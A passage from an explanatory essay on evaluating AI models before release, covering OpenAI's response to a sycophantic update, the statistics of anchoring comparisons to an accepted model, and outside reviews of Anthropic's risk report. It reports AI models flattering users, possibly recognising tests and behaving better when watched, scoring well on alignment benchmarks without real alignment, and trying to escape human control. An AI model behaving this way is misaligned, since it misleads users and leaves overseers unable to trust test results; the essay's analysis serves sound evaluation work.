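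OpenAI then changed its release process so that concerns about behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can block a launch even when A/B results are good and the concerns rest on proxy measures or testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations, planned an opt-in early test phase, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

The episode is strong evidence that users preferring a new model to the old one is not enough to justify releasing it. It is weaker evidence against comparisons in general, because comparing the two models' sycophancy would probably have caught the problem, and OpenAI considered the old version good enough to restore. The release process lacked a measure of sycophancy and a rule that a bad result would stop the launch.

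### Anchoring comparisons to an accepted model

Another argument for comparative tests is that absolute ratings are noisy. Suppose people rate answers from 0 to 10, their leniency varies with a standard deviation of 2, and each rating also has random error with a standard deviation of 1. If different people rate the two models, the difference between two ratings has a variance of $2 \times (4+1) = 10$. If the same person rates both, their leniency cancels and the variance is 2. The developer therefore needs five times as many ratings to detect the same difference with separate raters. Some raters who cannot tell a 7 from an 8 can still pick the better of two answers, as GPT-5 did when Landesberg showed it both at once.

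The developer can keep this sensitivity and prevent slow decline by comparing every candidate with the same accepted model instead of the latest release. Suppose labelled tests show that the accepted model fails on at most 0.4% of prompts. Both models then answer a new set of prompts, and labels on their answers show that the candidate's failure rate is at most 0.3 percentage points higher. The candidate then fails on at most 0.7% of prompts, within a 1% limit. If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, the conclusion holds with at least 95% confidence.

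This argument compares two failure rates, both of which come from labelled failures, and a preference win rate could not replace either one. The accepted model's rate also needs to be measured again when users change what they ask, because a model that failed on 0.4% of last year's prompts may fail on a larger share of this year's.

### Can a measured level of risk be trusted?

A developer cannot measure the most serious risks by running 300 trials and counting the catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its risk ratings on evidence about what the company's models can do, how they behave in tests and which safeguards would limit the damage. Its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low". Unlike a labelled failure rate, neither rating corresponds to a known rate of outcomes.

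The report anchors one of its own arguments to accepted models, reasoning that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This anchor could fail mainly if capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow, which the report lists as a limitation. It also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the results will understate the risk in use, however many tests Anthropic runs.

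In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

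A low reading is good evidence of low risk only if the same method would have given a higher reading when the risk was high. The developer can calculate this in the example with 300 trials, where a model with a 3% failure rate would pass only about 0.01% of the time. The reviewers could not make such a calculation for Anthropic's rating. They also called their review "relatively lightweight", based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

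Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the difficulty is general. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks show only that models have learned to do well on those benchmarks. A developer can set a numerical limit on such a score, but if no one knows how the score relates to real behaviour, the limit has the same defect as a cutoff on an uncalibrated reward.

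Reviewers can also agree on the overall level of risk but disagree about whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Models scored too close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability for the tests to register further gains. Saturated tests like these can still show that an ability has reached some level, but not how far it exceeds that level.

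METR's reason for accepting the "low" rating on misalignment also holds only for a limited time. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion does not apply to a more capable successor, even one that does equally well on every alignment test.
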